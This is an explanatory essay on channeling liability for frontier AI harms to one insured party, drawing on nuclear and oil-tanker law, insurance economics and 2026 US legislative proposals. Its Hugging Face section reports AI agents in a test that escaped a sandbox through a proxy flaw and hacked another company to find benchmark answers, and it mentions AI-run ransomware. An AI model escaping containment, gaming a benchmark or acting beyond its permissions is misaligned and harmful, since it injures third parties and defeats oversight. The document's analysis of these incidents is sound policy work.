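# Channeling liability for frontier AI harms to a single insured party

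## What channeling liability means and what problem it addresses

Channeling is a legal rule that directs all claims for one type of accident to one named party and bars or restricts claims against everyone else involved. Tanker law channels claims for oil spills to the shipowner, and nuclear law channels claims for reactor accidents to the company that runs the plant. Both must carry insurance, and neither can usually avoid liability by showing that it was careful. Some writers now propose a similar rule for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The rule would make one party liable when an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision, harms a stranger.

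Several firms are usually involved in building and using an AI agent. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a user who tells a general-purpose model to make money, which the model does by hacking into bank accounts. Suppose that one company (the developer) trained the model, a second (the deployer) built it into a subscription service for small businesses, and a shop with four employees (the operator) subscribed and typed the instruction. (In nuclear law, "operator" means the company that a state licenses to run a plant.) The people who lost their savings had no dealings with any of the three. Under ordinary accident law, they would have to work out whom to sue and then, in most cases, prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. The developer could blame the deployer for weakening a safeguard, the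 deployer could blame the model, and both could blame the shop.

Firms have less market incentive to make a product safe when its victims are strangers rather than customers. Shavell (2005) points out in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that customers who understand a product's dangers treat the expected harm as part of its price. In that case, a firm can charge more for a safer product, and a legal duty to insure tends to do more harm than good. Strangers don't buy the product, so they exert no such pressure. Trout (2025) gives an extreme case in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, in which a model still in testing copies itself to outside servers and commits several major cybercrimes. The developer has not sold anything yet, so there are no customers to take their business elsewhere.

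### Five rules that usually travel together

A channeling regime normally combines five rules, and a legislature can adopt any of them without the others.

Strict liability makes a party pay for harm without proof that it was careless. The Paris Convention is a nuclear liability treaty whose members are mostly Western European. Its official commentary, the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020), justifies strict liability by the special dangers of nuclear activity and the difficulty of proving negligence in so complex a technology. Exclusive liability puts the whole claim on one party, so victims cannot sue anyone else. A liability limit caps what the liable party must pay for one accident. Compulsory cover requires that party to hold insurance or another financial guarantee before the activity may take place. Direct action lets a victim claim straight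 from the insurer, which helps when the liable company is bankrupt.

Many existing laws combine only some of the features of a channeling regime. Under the Paris Convention, the national law of the court hearing the case determines whether victims can sue the insurer directly. The convention sets a minimum amount for the plant operator's liability, and some member states have removed the cap while still requiring only a limited amount of insurance. Most American states require car owners to carry insurance, but no rule shields the carmaker from lawsuits.

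The limit on liability protects the defendant and is usually justified on commercial grounds. Faure and Vanden Borre (2008), in *Compensating Nuclear Damage*, explain that governments set the nuclear limit at the amount insurers could cover. Victims bear any loss above that amount unless the state pays. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, make the same point about the American limit, which caps what the industry owes but not the damage.

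Exclusivity is the strangest of the five, because it gives victims fewer defendants than ordinary law does. The Nuclear Energy Agency gives two reasons for it. If victims could sue every builder and supplier of a plant, each would need its own policy against the same catastrophe, and insurers have limited capacity. With a single liable party, all of that capacity can go into one large policy. Having a single defendant also avoids long suits and countersuits over who is legally responsible. The drawback is that a supplier whose defective part caused the accident owes the victims nothing.

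That supplier may still have to pay if the law allows recourse, the right of the party that paid the victims to recover the money from someone else who contributed to the accident. Channeling always determines who pays first, but it determines who pays in the end only when there is no recourse. The Paris Convention bars recourse against suppliers because they would otherwise all have to buy insurance again. It makes two exceptions, allowing the plant operator to recover from an individual who intended the damage and from anyone who expressly agreed to recourse in a contract. In the hacked bank accounts case, a developer with a right of recourse could compensate the victims and then reclaim the money from a deployer that had switched off a safeguard. A deployer that knew this in advance would have a reason to leave the safeguard on.

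Lawyers also distinguish legal from economic channeling. Under legal channeling, as in the Paris Convention, only the named party can be held liable. Under economic channeling, ordinary liability survives, so a victim can sue a supplier and win, but the named party's insurance pays. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the American statute on nuclear liability, uses economic channeling: the plant operator's insurance covers anyone liable for the accident. Faure and Vanden Borre report that after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor, a single law firm represented the plant's operator, designer and builder. Because the same insurance covered all three, they had little to gain by blaming one another. Victims may hardly notice which form applies, but a supplier might, since under economic channeling a court can still publicly find it at fault even though it pays nothing.

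### When the harm is larger than the firm

Liability is supposed to make firms careful by making them pay for the harm they cause. This works badly when the damages exceed everything the firm owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an injurer with $30,000 who faces a liability of $100,000. The injurer will treat it exactly like a liability of $30,000, because that is all the injurer can lose. Such a party is judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the full damages it may cause and therefore has too little incentive to prevent the harm. Even a large company is judgment-proof if the accident is large enough. Van der Merwe and colleagues therefore list, as one of the limits of accident law for AI, that damages give a company no financial reason to prevent harm beyond its own resources.

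Suppose an AI accident would cost $20 billion. A precaution, such as closer monitoring of what agents do, costs $10 million a year and cuts the yearly probability of the accident from 0.10% to 0.02%. This reduces expected harm by $16 million a year (0.08% of $20 billion), so the precaution is worth buying. But a strictly liable firm with assets of $5 billion cannot lose more than that, so the precaution saves it only $4 million a year (0.08% of $5 billion). The firm skips the precaution because it costs more than it saves the firm.

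The same gap affects whether the firm enters the business at all. Without the precaution, the activity imposes expected harm of $20 million a year, of which the firm bears $5 million, so the firm would go ahead with a project that earned $8 million a year. Yet even with the precaution, the project would cost society $14 million a year, with $10 million spent on the precaution and $4 million in remaining expected harm.

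Strict liability, which channeling regimes usually include, makes the problem of care somewhat worse. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes proper care owes nothing if harm occurs, whereas under strict liability, care only makes it less likely that the firm will have to pay. If courts judged care accurately, a firm in the example would take the precaution under a negligence rule once its assets passed $10 billion, because 0.10% of $10 billion equals the cost of the precaution. Under strict liability it would need $12.5 billion. Shavell proves the general result. Neither rule would lead the firm with $5 billion to take the precaution.

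Insurance could close the gap, but this firm has little reason to buy it, which is the economic argument for making insurance compulsory. Three-quarters of the premium on a $20 billion policy would pay for losses above $5 billion, which the firm would not bear anyway. In Shavell's model, a judgment-proof firm that is indifferent to risk buys no insurance, and one that dislikes risk buys it only if its assets exceed a threshold.

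Suppose the law requires a $20 billion policy, and the insurer charges the expected cost of claims, adjusting the price to the firm's precautions. The premium is $20 million a year without the monitoring and $4 million with it. Spending $10 million on monitoring now saves the firm $16 million in premiums, so the firm faces the same costs and benefits as society.

Less than full cover can also work, but how much is needed depends on whether the firm's own money stays at risk. If the law caps liability at the amount of the cover, the firm's only motive to take care is a lower premium, and that saving reaches $10 million only when cover reaches $12.5 billion. If the firm's own $5 billion remains at risk for losses above the policy limit, $7.5 billion of cover is enough. Shavell's 2005 analysis shows that, when the insurer can observe care, the motive depends on the sum of the cover and the assets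 still exposed.

The table shows how much the firm saves each year by taking the precaution. The firm has a financial reason to take it only if that saving is at least $10 million.

| Required cover | Premium tracks risk; liability capped at the cover | Premium tracks risk; firm's $5 billion also at stake | Flat premium; firm's $5 billion also at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $4 million | $8 million | $4 million |
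| $7.5 billion | $6 million | $10 million | $4 million |
| $12.5 billion | $10 million | $14 million | $4 million |
| $20 billion | $16 million | $16 million | $0 |

A flat premium never restores the firm's motive to take the precaution, because the insurer charges the same price whatever the firm does. At best, the firm keeps the $4 million motive it had without insurance. It loses that too as cover approaches $20 billion, because the insurer takes over the loss the firm would have borne. Where the law caps liability at the amount of cover, the precaution saves the firm nothing at any level of cover. Shavell concludes more generally that full compulsory cover leads to efficient care if insurers can observe how careful firms are, and to no care at all if they cannot.

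Another remedy, suggested by Shavell, is to extend liability to parties that have assets of their own and some control over the injurer, such as a parent company. Exclusive liability does the opposite by shielding everyone except the named party, so it is hard to defend on safety grounds unless that party can control most of the risk and carries a great deal of insurance. Regulators could also require firms to hold a minimum level of assets. This does not weaken anyone's incentive to take care, but it excludes firms that could easily pay for the expected harm and could not pay for the worst case. A regulator can also order a precaution directly if it knows which one to order. The firm still would not pay for the harm that remains, so regulation alone leaves too many firms in the business.

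### Moral hazard and the insurer's tools

Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. It explains the last column of the table, and Trout notes that it grows with the size of the policy. Insurers have an interest in limiting it because they pay for the accidents.

An insurer's simplest tool is the deductible, the first part of every loss, which the insured firm pays itself. The insurer can also charge lower premiums to firms that take precautions, and inspect them to check that the precautions exist. It can make cover depend on particular safety practices, or refuse to insure a firm at all. Refusal is an ordinary business decision in a voluntary market, but where cover is compulsory it becomes closer to a licensing power, because a firm that no insurer will accept is not allowed to operate.

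An insurer needs to know more to price a precaution correctly than to require it. To price the monitoring in the example, it would have to know that monitoring cuts the risk from 0.10% to 0.02%, and it can't estimate those figures from past accidents because none have happened. It can make monitoring a condition of cover if it knows only that the monitoring is worth having and is in place. A firm that must be insured to operate would then have to install it, even at a flat premium. Conditions may therefore matter more than prices for rare disasters, at least until insurers have enough data to price the risk.

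Even policy conditions can cover only the precautions that an inspector can verify. Shavell notes that an insurer can often confirm cheaply that a safety device has been installed, but that the training of a nuclear plant's staff is much harder to judge from outside. Similarly, an inspector at an AI company can confirm that a monitoring system is running, but will have more trouble finding out whether anyone acts on its alerts.

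Compulsory insurance that lets victims claim directly from the insurer also weakens the insurer's usual right to reject a claim when the policyholder has broken the policy's terms. Rejection would punish the victims for the firm's breach, so lawmakers who want to protect victims have good reason to forbid it. The insurer must then check the firm's compliance before an accident happens.

Scholars disagree about how well insurers reduce harm. Ben-Shahar and Logue argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that private insurers have advantages in collecting and using information about risk, and could regulate some areas of safety better than government. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company and favours a narrow insurance mandate for frontier developers, presents evidence on both sides. Insurers have funded safety research, audited their customers and enforced private safety codes. They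 have also underpriced risk to win market share, and some have encouraged box-checking that did more to protect policyholders from liability than to prevent harm. Trout concludes that insurance can reduce harm overall only where the insurer's incentives are closer to the public interest than the firm's. A judgment-proof firm is the clearest candidate, because an insurer with a $20 billion policy has far more to lose than a client with $5 billion in assets.

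### Two tests for a channeling regime

A channeling statute can lead to more or less care depending on what insurers observe and how they respond, so its effect on safety can't be predicted from theory alone. The historical cases are more informative, and each can be judged by whether safety practice changed and whether victims were paid quickly and in full.

Useful evidence about safety shows a change in equipment, procedures or accident rates and gives some reason to credit liability or insurance for it. The credit is often harder to establish because governments tend to tighten safety regulation and liability law after the same disaster, so their effects are hard to separate. Payment can be judged by comparing what victims received with what they lost, and by how long after the accident they were paid.

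A liability regime can meet one goal and fail at another. A $20 billion policy at a flat premium would compensate every victim in the worked example, but it would also remove the firm's last financial reason to prevent the accident. A policy with a low limit from a well-run insurer can pay victims within months but still leave them bearing most of the loss.

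## Who would pay for a frontier AI accident in the United States today

The United States has no channeling rule for AI. A stranger harmed by an AI agent must pick a defendant, prove a case under state accident law, and hope the defendant has the money or insurance to pay. In 2026, AI agents broke into a series of outside computer systems. These incidents make it possible to trace how such a claim would proceed, although courts have decided very little so far.

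### The Hugging Face breach

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed that an intruder had stolen credentials and moved through its internal systems for most of four days. On July 21, OpenAI acknowledged that the intruder was its own AI. According to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, OpenAI had been testing its models on a hacking benchmark in a sealed environment, with their safety guardrails switched off. The models found an unknown flaw in the proxy meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the benchmark's answers. About 1,200 agents took part, according to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese account of a later Senate hearing.

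Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI. It asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions and for $100 million worth of computing power to strengthen the wider community's defenses. When CSIS wrote, OpenAI had agreed to neither request.

OpenAI had trained the models and was running them itself, in what Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) describes as an internal test. No outside deployer or customer was involved. Channeling would therefore have changed little about whom to sue, because the claim would reach OpenAI whether the law named the developer, the deployer or the operator. It could still have changed what Hugging Face had to prove, because channeling regimes usually impose strict liability, and it could have added an insurer to help pay the claim. Exclusivity would have protected only outside suppliers, such as the maker of the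 faulty proxy if that was another company. Meta disclosed a similar case in early August, when one of its models hacked an outside company during a test.

When criminals run an AI agent, its operator and its developer are different parties. In July the security firm Sysdig documented a ransomware operation, JADEPUFFER, in which a person chose the target and an AI agent carried out every other step. Such an operator makes a poor defendant, since victims rarely find ransomware gangs and liability insurers generally refuse to cover deliberate crimes. In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the operator was a Chinese state actor. Victims of attacks like these will look for someone else to sue, most obviously the developer.

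### What the victim would have to prove

A negligence claim succeeds if the defendant owed the victim a duty of care, breached it, and caused a loss that the law compensates. Hugging Face would have little trouble showing causation. It could argue that OpenAI was careless to remove the guardrails from models it was testing for hacking ability while relying on a flawed proxy to contain them. OpenAI could answer that nobody knew of the flaw, and that a test of dangerous abilities has to let the model use them. A judge or jury would have to decide how careful a developer must be, with few precedents and no settled industry practice to guide them.

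A claim may also fail because of the kind of loss. Many American courts restrict negligence suits over purely financial harm by people or companies with no prior relationship to the defendant. A company that suffered only clean-up costs and lost working time might recover nothing, even if the developer was careless.

As incidents accumulate, developers will find it harder to claim that they were surprised. In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson 2026), the lawyer Elimu Kajunju argues that only the first company to have such an incident could say it did not know what its agents might do. Kajunju was discussing criminal law, where prosecutors must prove what the defendant knew. The argument is stronger in negligence, where it is enough that the developer should have foreseen the danger.

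Criminal law fits these cases poorly. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack anyone. Leonard Bailey, who once led a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the statute as it stands. Victims can also sue for their losses under the statute, but only if they show a violation.

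Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told senators that the reports on the breach would read like a confession if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". The comparison also shows a gap in civil law. An employer normally pays for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, however well it supervised them, but courts have no settled rule of that kind for software. Strict liability for AI developers would close most of this gap, and Ohm encouraged Congress to adopt it at the same hearing, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

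Product liability can make a seller pay for a defective product without proof of carelessness. But a claim about a product's design usually depends on whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer design, which brings back much of the argument over negligence. Courts disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims proceed against the maker of the Character.AI chatbot after a teenager's suicide, but that was an early ruling about harm to the app's own user. Product liability also requires that someone sold or supplied the product. It would do little for Hugging Face, because the models that attacked it were being tested, not used by a customer.

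In the hacked bank accounts case, the developer, the deployer and the four-person shop each have a different legal position. The deployer sells the finished service, so it is the natural target of a product claim. The developer could argue that it supplied only a component, and component makers are generally liable only for defects in the component itself or for their part in integrating it into the product. The shop sells no AI, so the victims would have to show that it was negligent in what it typed or failed to check.

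Suppose the victims lost $20 million, and a jury put 50% of the fault on the developer, 30% on the deployer and 20% on the shop. In some states the victims can collect the whole sum from any defendant at fault, so the developer would have to cover whatever the others could not pay. In other states each defendant owes only its own share. The victims would then bear the shop's $4 million share themselves, because a business with four employees will not have that much. A channeling rule would give them a single claim for the full $20 million, up to any liability limit.

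Lawyers call this division of liability unsettled, and the shortage of precedents is only one reason. Another is that both the developer and the user shape what a model does, as Eastland (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that it remains open whether developers have a legal duty to secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for their instructions. Victims therefore have to guess, to some extent, whom to sue. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a class action over alleged discrimination by hiring software, the plaintiffs sued the deployer, not the developer of the underlying model.

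### Contracts between the firms

Contracts cannot reduce what people who never signed them may claim, but they affect who bears the loss afterwards. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid it in the twelve months before the event, and CSIS reports that Anthropic and other model providers offer comparable terms.

Say the deployer in the example paid the developer $200,000 in fees that year, and the victims collected the full $20 million from the deployer. If the clause applies to the deployer's claim for reimbursement, the deployer can recover at most $200,000, or 1% of what it paid out. Providers make an exception for intellectual property and will cover a customer sued by a copyright holder, but they make none for bodily injury, fraud, cyberattacks or the independent acts of an agent.

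These clauses work somewhat like the ban on recourse in nuclear law, except that no law requires an AI deployer to insure the loss it is left with. Deployers have limited power to negotiate better terms. Because there are only a handful of frontier providers, even large companies report accepting terms they would refuse from any other kind of vendor. A small deployer has less leverage and fewer assets, so a large judgment could bankrupt it and leave the victims unpaid.

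### Insurance that is shrinking or small

A business that lost such a case would turn first to its ordinary liability policy. Insurers wrote most of these policies before generative AI spread, and the policies are generally thought to cover harm it causes, though that may change. State insurance commissioners have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to an April 2026 report by The Information that CSIS cites. More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. W.R. Berkley drafted one that bars any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's allegation alone could remove coverage.

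The 80% figure measures permission to use exclusions, whether or not insurers have added them to policies. AIG, for example, obtained an exclusion but said it had no current plans to use it. Businesses can still buy liability cover for bodily injury and property damage from defective AI, and separate cyber policies still cover privacy and security breaches involving AI.

Coverage for AI agents is less certain. On July 10, eleven days before OpenAI's admission, the body that writes standard American policy forms confirmed that it was drafting exclusions for them. Some existing policies cover the acts of a "user", and if that means an employee or contractor, they may not cover a rogue agent's acts. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer, estimated in July that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents lay in policies whose premiums had never accounted for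 it. A victim in 2026 might therefore collect from an insurer that did not know it was covering the risk. This would help compensate the victim but would not improve safety, because an insurer cannot charge for or inspect a risk it has not noticed.

Specialist insurers ask about AI, but their policies are small. Armilla offers up to $25 million per insured firm, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers up to $50 million. Some policies exclude the firms most likely to need them. AXA XL, a large insurer, covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT.

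Frontier developers have more cover, though not nearly enough for a catastrophe. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks. That would pay for at most 1.5% of the damage from the $20 billion accident in the earlier example. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit, five times OpenAI's reported cover, and is paying from its own funds. The settlement shows that a leading developer can pay a claim of that size without an insurer, although the claim did not arise from an accident. For losses up to a few billion dollars, the developer may be the only one of the three firms that is not judgment-proof. No firm in the chain has shown that it could pay for larger losses.

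Two features of the risk limit how much insurance is available. One flaw in a widely used model could harm thousands of businesses at once, and an insurer that covered many of them would face all their claims together. Insurers normally rely on only a few policyholders having a loss in any year. They also struggle to price the risk because they cannot see how their customers use AI or, where a developer restricts access to its strongest model, what that model can do.

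OpenAI and Anthropic have both reportedly considered setting up captives, which are insurance companies owned by the firm they insure. A captive holds the developer's own money, so unless it passes some of the risk to outside insurers, it neither adds to the total available for victims nor gives an outside party a financial reason to inspect the developer.

Many of these market figures come from press reports and from brokers and insurers that sell AI coverage and benefit when customers worry about exclusions. CSIS, which proposes a federal backstop for the largest losses, is mainly concerned that a lack of insurance will slow AI adoption. The dollar limits are more reliable than the forecasts because they describe coverage that firms have bought or can buy.

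### What Washington has proposed

Starting in September 2026, federal officials and legislators repeatedly took up AI liability. By mid-November, none of the proposals in the table had become law, and none is known to require anyone to carry insurance.

| Proposal | Who would be liable | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury Secretary Bessent and former White House AI czar Sacks | Whoever existing law reaches | Existing liability law |
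| AI Agent Accountability Act (Senators Hawley and Murphy) | Operators and developers | Operator: knew that its agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developer: lacked reasonable safeguards, and knew or should have known that the agent could hack |
| Draft CLAIM Act (Representative Trahan) | Developers | Published summaries promise easier suits by third parties but give no standard |
| Senate talks (Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar) | Developers of the most advanced models | Duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks |
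| Anthropic's draft bill | No liability rule reported | Mandatory testing and a federal power to block models |
| White House task force, November | No new party | Agencies ease their own enforcement for at least 12 months |

According to Eastland, Bessent and Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules. Their approach would resolve none of the uncertainties described above, including whether developers owe strangers a duty at all. It relies on the threat of lawsuits to make developers careful, but that threat is a weak deterrent when no one can predict who would lose.

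The administration has also wavered on enforcement. On October 9 its AI task force warned developers that they must report and fix security incidents or face unspecified consequences. By November 12 the task force was urging agencies to limit regulatory liability so that companies would report more (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). That advice concerns penalties from regulators, so private victims could presumably still sue. More reporting may eventually give insurers the incident data they need to set prices and now lack. But developers have less to fear from regulators while the law on private claims is still unclear.

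The Hawley–Murphy bill is the most detailed of the new proposals. It aims to make both operators and developers liable for hacking incidents, according to Hawley's October 1 press release, carried by Targeted News Service. The standards in the table come from 葉, who adds that the bill would amend the federal hacking statute, create civil and criminal liability, and let the US and state attorneys general prosecute. Hawley had earlier spoken of "reckless" design by AI firms, but the reported test for developers is closer to ordinary negligence.

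Under that test, OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its models might be able to hack, since it was measuring that ability. The bill would thus remove the problem of intent, but the case would still depend on whether the sealed environment was a reasonable safeguard. The bill would also increase the number of defendants, whereas channeling would reduce it to one.

Trahan's draft concentrates on developers. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported on October 7 that the draft would make it easier for third parties like Hugging Face to sue them. The published summaries don't mention protecting deployers or operators, as a channeling rule would.

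The Senate negotiators are working on something closer to safety regulation. Their bill would let the government block the release of unsafe models and would override state AI laws, though no text had appeared by mid-September (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the commerce secretary might also gain the power to demand proof of reasonable precautions. A duty that the government enforces does not automatically give victims a right to sue. The override could matter more to victims than the duty, because if it covered state accident law, it would remove the negligence claim on which most of them now depend.

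Anthropic's draft bill also aims to prevent harm. The government could block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of human control. Developers would have to test their models, publish the findings and give independent evaluators access. In *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*, Ghaffary (2026) mentions no provision on who would pay if these measures failed.

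An older bill comes nearer to channeling than any of these. Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) explains that the bill would treat AI systems as products, ending the dispute over whether software counts as one. Developers would face strict liability, as well as claims for defective design and failure to warn. Deployers would be liable for misuse and unauthorized modifications, but could ask a court to dismiss them from a case if the developer was available and solvent, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). The solvency condition addresses the judgment-proof problem by keeping the deployer in the case when the developer can't pay, whereas channeling regimes rely on compulsory insurance. The bill defines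 deployers to include anyone who uses the system for their own purposes, so it covers the shop as well as the company that sold it the service.

Other drafts distribute liability differently. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft of March 2026, would put a duty of care on both developers and deployers, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). As PYMNTS describes it, a bill from Senator Cynthia Lummis would let developers whose tools are used by licensed professionals claim immunity if they published key facts about the model's design. That would leave more of the risk with the doctor or lawyer using the tool.

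Bills that the present Congress does not pass will lapse when the next one convenes in January 2027. Democrats, who won both chambers in November, plan AI legislation that may clarify when companies are responsible for harm, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters report. At the time of that report, they had not settled on a specific bill.

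## The tanker conventions: liability channeled to the shipowner

Tanker law channels liability to the shipowner because the victims of a 1967 wreck could hardly get anyone to pay. On March 18 of that year, the Torrey Canyon, one of the largest ships afloat, ran onto a reef off Cornwall. Over the next twelve days it lost its entire cargo of 119,000 tonnes of crude oil, which reached south-west England, the Channel Islands and Brittany. Britain, which bombed the wreck, spent more than £3 million on the response, and France spent 38.3 million francs.

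Britain sued the US-based owners of the ship and the cargo. The owners blamed the pollution on the bombing, and Britain could not prove negligence or a defect in the ship, according to IGP&I, IOPC Funds and ITOPF's *Liability and Compensation for Ship-source Oil Pollution in the Marine Environment* (2021), a joint guide from shipowners' insurers, the international compensation funds and a spill-response organization. American law let a shipowner limit its liability to the value of what was left of the vessel, and a US court awarded $50, the value of a surviving lifeboat. A larger judgment would have been hard to enforce because the owners had no assets in Britain or France. The two governments recovered more by having sister ships arrested in Singapore and Rotterdam. Years after the wreck, each settled for about £1.5 million, much less than it had spent.

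Prime Minister Harold Wilson took the problem to the United Nations shipping agency, now called the International Maritime Organization (IMO). In May 1967 the agency drew up 21 proposals for study, including compulsory liability insurance for all ships and a rule that owners pay for damage "without consideration of negligence". A conference in Brussels turned these ideas into the Civil Liability Convention of November 29, 1969, which took effect in 1975.

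### Why the shipowner and not the cargo owner

The shipowner was a more practical choice than the owner of the oil, whom the conference could have made liable instead. A victim can look up a ship's registered owner, but traders may sell a cargo of crude several times during one voyage. The shipowner chooses the crew and maintains the hull, or hires the company that does. Shipowners already had mutual insurers for their liabilities to others, so the treaty could make an existing kind of insurance compulsory.

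Oil companies also bear part of the cost, since tankers sail to supply them. On the same day, the conference adopted a resolution on creating a compensation fund. The preamble to the resulting 1971 Fund Convention states that the shipping industry should not bear the whole cost of spills and that "the oil cargo interests" should carry part of it. The fund began work in 1978.

In 1968, before governments had agreed on a treaty, seven oil companies that ran tankers set up TOVALOP, a scheme under which tanker owners voluntarily accepted strict liability up to a limit based on the ship's tonnage. A companion scheme, CRISTAL, collected money from the owners of oil cargoes to pay claims above that limit. Both closed in 1997, once the treaties had made them redundant.

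Governments revised the two treaties in 1992. The new versions, which took effect in 1996, raised the limits and extended cover from coastal waters to as far as 200 nautical miles from shore. By the end of 2025, 123 states belonged to the 1992 Fund. The United States has never joined and relies on its own statute.

### The 1992 convention, article by article

IOPC Funds' *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025) reprints the treaties with their current limits. Article I restricts the Civil Liability Convention to seagoing vessels that carry oil in bulk, and to persistent oils such as crude and heavy fuel oil, which do not evaporate quickly. Victims can claim for clean-up, damaged property and lost income, so a fisherman or hotel owner can recover purely financial losses that many American courts would exclude from a negligence suit. For harm to the environment, the convention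 covers only lost profits and the cost of reasonable restoration work.

Article III makes the registered owner strictly liable and allows only a few defenses. The owner owes nothing if it proves that the damage resulted from war or from an exceptional and irresistible natural event, that a third party intentionally caused all of the damage, or that a government caused all of it by neglecting lights or other navigational aids. A victim who contributed to the damage may lose some or all of the claim.

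The defense for deliberate acts by third parties would matter a great deal in an AI statute. The person behind JADEPUFFER, the ransomware operation described earlier, intended to do damage, so the model's developer could try to put all the blame on that person. Tanker law makes this defense difficult to use because the owner must prove that the third party "wholly" caused the damage. A developer whose weak safeguards contributed to the damage would fail the same test.

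The channeling itself is in Article III(4). It bars any claim against the owner outside the convention, so victims cannot get around the limits by suing for ordinary negligence. It also bars pollution claims, under the convention or any other law, against these parties:

- the crew and the owner's other employees or agents
- the pilot and anyone else who performs services for the ship
- any charterer (a company that hires the ship), manager or operator
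- salvors working with the owner's consent or on official instructions
- anyone taking measures to prevent or reduce pollution

The employees and agents of everyone in the last three groups share the protection. The 1969 version protected only the owner's employees and agents. A party loses this protection if its own conduct caused the damage and it either intended the damage or acted recklessly, knowing that pollution was likely. Ordinary carelessness does not meet that standard, nor does gross carelessness by someone who failed to see the danger.

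The list does not include the shipbuilder, the cargo owner or the owner of another vessel in a collision, so national law determines whether victims can sue them. Tanker channeling is therefore less complete than nuclear channeling, which leaves victims with one defendant. It was also unclear whether the list covered the companies that inspect and certify ships, an issue in the litigation over the Erika and the Prestige.

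Article III(5) preserves the owner's recourse against third parties, including the protected ones. A shipowner can pay the victims of a charterer's mistake and then sue the charterer, if national law or the contract between them gives the owner a claim. The Paris Convention, by contrast, bars recourse against nuclear suppliers, with two exceptions.

Article V caps the owner's liability according to the ship's gross tonnage, a measure of its internal volume. The convention states the caps in special drawing rights (SDR), the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, which was worth about $1.40 in 2021. The cap is SDR 4.51 million for ships of up to 5,000 tons and rises by SDR 631 for each additional ton, to a maximum of SDR 89.77 million at about 140,000 tons. These amounts date from November 2003, and inflation has since reduced their value. An owner loses the cap only through its own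 intent or recklessness, the same test under which a protected party loses its shield.

To use the liability limit, the owner must deposit that amount, or a guarantee for it, with a court. Article VI then stops claimants from pursuing the owner's other assets and requires courts to release any ship that claimants have had arrested. Once the money is available, victims can no longer press for payment by having ships arrested, as Britain and France successfully did in 1967. In exchange, they get an insured defendant and, under Article IX, the right to sue in the courts of the state where the damage occurred.

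Article VII requires any ship carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil as cargo to have insurance or another guarantee up to its limit. A government must certify the cover, and the ship must carry the certificate. Member states may not let ships under their own flag trade without one, and must also ensure that foreign tankers using their ports are insured, including those registered in countries outside the treaty. An owner that switches to a non-member's flag therefore still needs insurance to use members' ports. For most ships the insurer is a protection and indemnity club, a mutual that shipowners own.

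Victims can claim directly from the insurer. The insurer may rely on the liability limit even where the owner has lost the right to limit liability. It may also use most of the owner's defenses, but not bankruptcy, and can refuse to pay if the owner caused the damage through willful misconduct. It cannot raise any other defense based on its dealings with the owner, such as an unpaid premium or a breached safety condition.

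### The layers above the owner

The owner's liability limit falls far short of the losses from a large spill. The 1992 Fund, run by member governments, adds a second layer of compensation that brings the total available for one accident to SDR 203 million. It also pays when the owner has a valid defense, such as a natural disaster, and when the owner is insolvent and has too little insurance or none. It does not cover damage from acts of war or spills from warships, and claimants must show that the oil came from a ship.

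A third layer, the Supplementary Fund, has been available since March 2005 and brings the total to SDR 750 million. Membership is optional, and only 34 states had joined by the end of 2025.

Suppose a tanker of 100,000 gross tons causes a spill in a state that belongs to all three schemes. The owner's limit is SDR 4.51 million for the first 5,000 tons plus SDR 631 for each of the other 95,000, which comes to SDR 64.455 million. The 1992 Fund pays up to SDR 138.545 million more, and the Supplementary Fund up to another SDR 547 million. The table shows how much the owner and each fund would pay, in millions of SDR, as the damage grows.

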